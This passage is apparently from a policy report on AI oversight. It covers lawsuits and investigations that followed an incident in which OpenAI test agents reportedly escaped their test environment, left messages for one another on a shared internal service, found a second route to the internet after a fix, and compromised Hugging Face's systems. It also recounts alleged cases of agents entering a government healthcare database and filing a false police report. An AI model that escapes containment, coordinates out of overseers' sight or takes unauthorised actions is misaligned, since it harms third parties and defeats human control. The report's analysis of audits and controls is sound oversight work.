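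In its unfair competition claim, the state alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it developed and tested its models. According to Bonta, the company assured the public that it kept its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. Wildeford saw this legal risk in voluntary promises.

The public nuisance claim depends less on what OpenAI promised. A public nuisance harms a community or a considerable number of people, and the state argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on a connected computer. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains that the state also has to weigh the harm against the social value of the conduct. OpenAI can argue that measuring a model's hacking ability helps protect the public. The state can answer that the company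 could have measured it more safely.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

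OpenAI rejects this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. METR's findings about other developers support his point that the problem is widespread, but they aren't evidence against the allegation that OpenAI misled the public about its own controls.

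The state is seeking injunctions, civil penalties, the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, and any profits from the alleged misconduct. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to introduce monitoring systems and secure testing environments. Such an order would probably matter more than the penalties, which are $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000. The total could be much higher if the court counted, for example, each misleading statement separately.

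When California filed the suit, no court had ruled on whether OpenAI had broken the law or created a nuisance. The state could sue without a new AI statute or a reportable incident. But a judge may take years to decide what a certifier could have written into its requirements beforehand, such as how isolated a test environment must be.

### Subpoenas and other inquiries

Other states had acted sooner. On 3 August, a coalition of 15 states led by Iowa's Attorney General demanded transparency from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Alabama followed with a subpoena on 24 August. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* reports that the state asked for the names of employees who had raised safety concerns. Those employees could give the state details OpenAI had left out of its public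 account, but the prospect of being named might discourage others from raising concerns in writing.

Bonta opened his investigation in September, having approved OpenAI's corporate restructuring the year before. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico report, describes a binding agreement from that time that required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model. OpenAI could therefore no longer change some of its safety promises on its own. However, neither of the lawsuit's two claims is for breach of that agreement.

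The Federal Trade Commission, which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices in the United States, is also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. An official confirmed the inquiry on 30 September, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so the intrusion could not have prompted it.

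Private groups have sued too. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the fund, Public Citizen and two other organisations accuse Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of violating California's Unfair Competition Law. They open with examples involving OpenAI and Anthropic, alleging, for instance, that one agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and another sent a false report to Philadelphia police.

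Under the Unfair Competition Law, the private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property because of the conduct. Someone who only faces a greater risk from AI agents might struggle to show this. Bonta, as Attorney General, can sue on behalf of the public without showing such a loss.

### Whether a certificate would have covered internal testing

A certificate limited to a commercial product would probably have missed the problem, because the prototype was not for sale and OpenAI had removed safeguards that it used in its products. In OpenAI's later tests, the software and instructions used around models in the commercial version of ChatGPT could make models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same evaluation. An assessor could have correctly certified the product while OpenAI ran a much more dangerous configuration internally.

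Certifying the company's management system might not have helped much either. OpenAI holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but such a certificate may exclude research systems, and auditors do not have to try to break out of a test environment.

A certificate could cover internal testing if the rules required it, and Illinois's rules for frameworks already apply to internal use. A certifier that examined the whole company, as *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends, could have required OpenAI to show that agents with reduced safeguards could not reach outside systems, even if they gained control of the service that supplied their software.

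Developers can fairly object to certifying every experiment, because researchers change their test environments often and a six-month review before each change would slow safety research. The certifier could instead set minimum conditions for the environment and let developers change the experiments inside it. OpenAI now recommends several independent layers of security, on the assumption that a capable model may defeat any one of them.

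### What a yearly audit could have found

Agents used flaws that the software's developer did not know about, so an ordinary auditor would have had little chance of finding them. OpenAI fixed the weakness it discovered on 5 July, but agents found another route to the internet three days later. An audit that identified only the original flaw could have led to the same repair without preventing the intrusion.

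An auditor could have seen that something was wrong without finding either flaw. Many agents shared one set of credentials for the internal service, which made it harder to limit or trace what each one did. The agents had also been leaving messages there since May. An auditor who sampled the service's records, or asked the team that had noticed forbidden internet access, could have discovered the behaviour before the attack.

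The timing of an audit would have mattered a great deal. The agents' notes began on 12 May, 60 days before the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems began on 11 July. An auditor who visited on one random day of the year would have had a 16% chance of arriving in that period. A 90-day audit starting on a random day would have had about a 41% chance (149/365) of overlapping with it by at least one day, though one day might have been too short to find anything.

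These figures are based on the assumptions that the agents' behaviour was unrelated to the auditor's visit and that the auditor looked in the right place. OpenAI's staff saw parts of the evidence and did not recognise its importance, but they had an evaluation to finish. An outside assessor would have had less reason to treat the activity as a nuisance or an interesting result.

An earlier audit might also have helped indirectly. If an assessor in 2025 had required staff to stop any evaluation in which agents breached their network limits, the alert of 27 June could have ended the run. Continuous monitoring by the assessor would have had the best chance of catching the problem, but a yearly audit does not include it.

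### Who could have ordered a halt

OpenAI could have stopped the evaluation at any time. Staff considered stopping it after the alert of 27 June and advised that it wasn't necessary. No outside authority could have made a better decision that day, because none knew about the alert. The attack ended three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July.

After the disclosure, OpenAI acted faster than the authorities. It stopped the hacking evaluation by 20 July and halted all training and use of the research prototype on 25 July. According to Gizmodo, the top prosecutors of states including Florida, Texas and Utah demanded that OpenAI stop the tests until it could show they were under control. This demand was not a court order, and California asked a court for an injunction on 16 November, about four months after the attack.

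California could have asked a judge for an emergency order much earlier if it had known of an immediate danger. A court can restrain a public nuisance even if no AI law gives a regulator the power to stop a model. But the state would have needed evidence from inside OpenAI and would have had to persuade a judge who might know little about AI evaluations.

The European Commission's power to restrict or recall a model would have been poorly suited to this intrusion. The power did not take effect until August, and a recall removes a model from customers in the EU but would not necessarily stop a company in San Francisco from testing an unreleased model on its own computers.

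A rule about restarting dangerous tests could have made more difference. On 5 July, OpenAI knew that agents had taken control of part of its research infrastructure, and it resumed hacking evaluations two days later. If the law had required an outside assessor's approval to resume, the assessor could have asked why agents were exchanging messages and whether they had another way out. The delay caused by this review might have prevented the attack. But the assessor might also have approved the repairs that OpenAI's staff considered sufficient, since neither yet knew about the second flaw.
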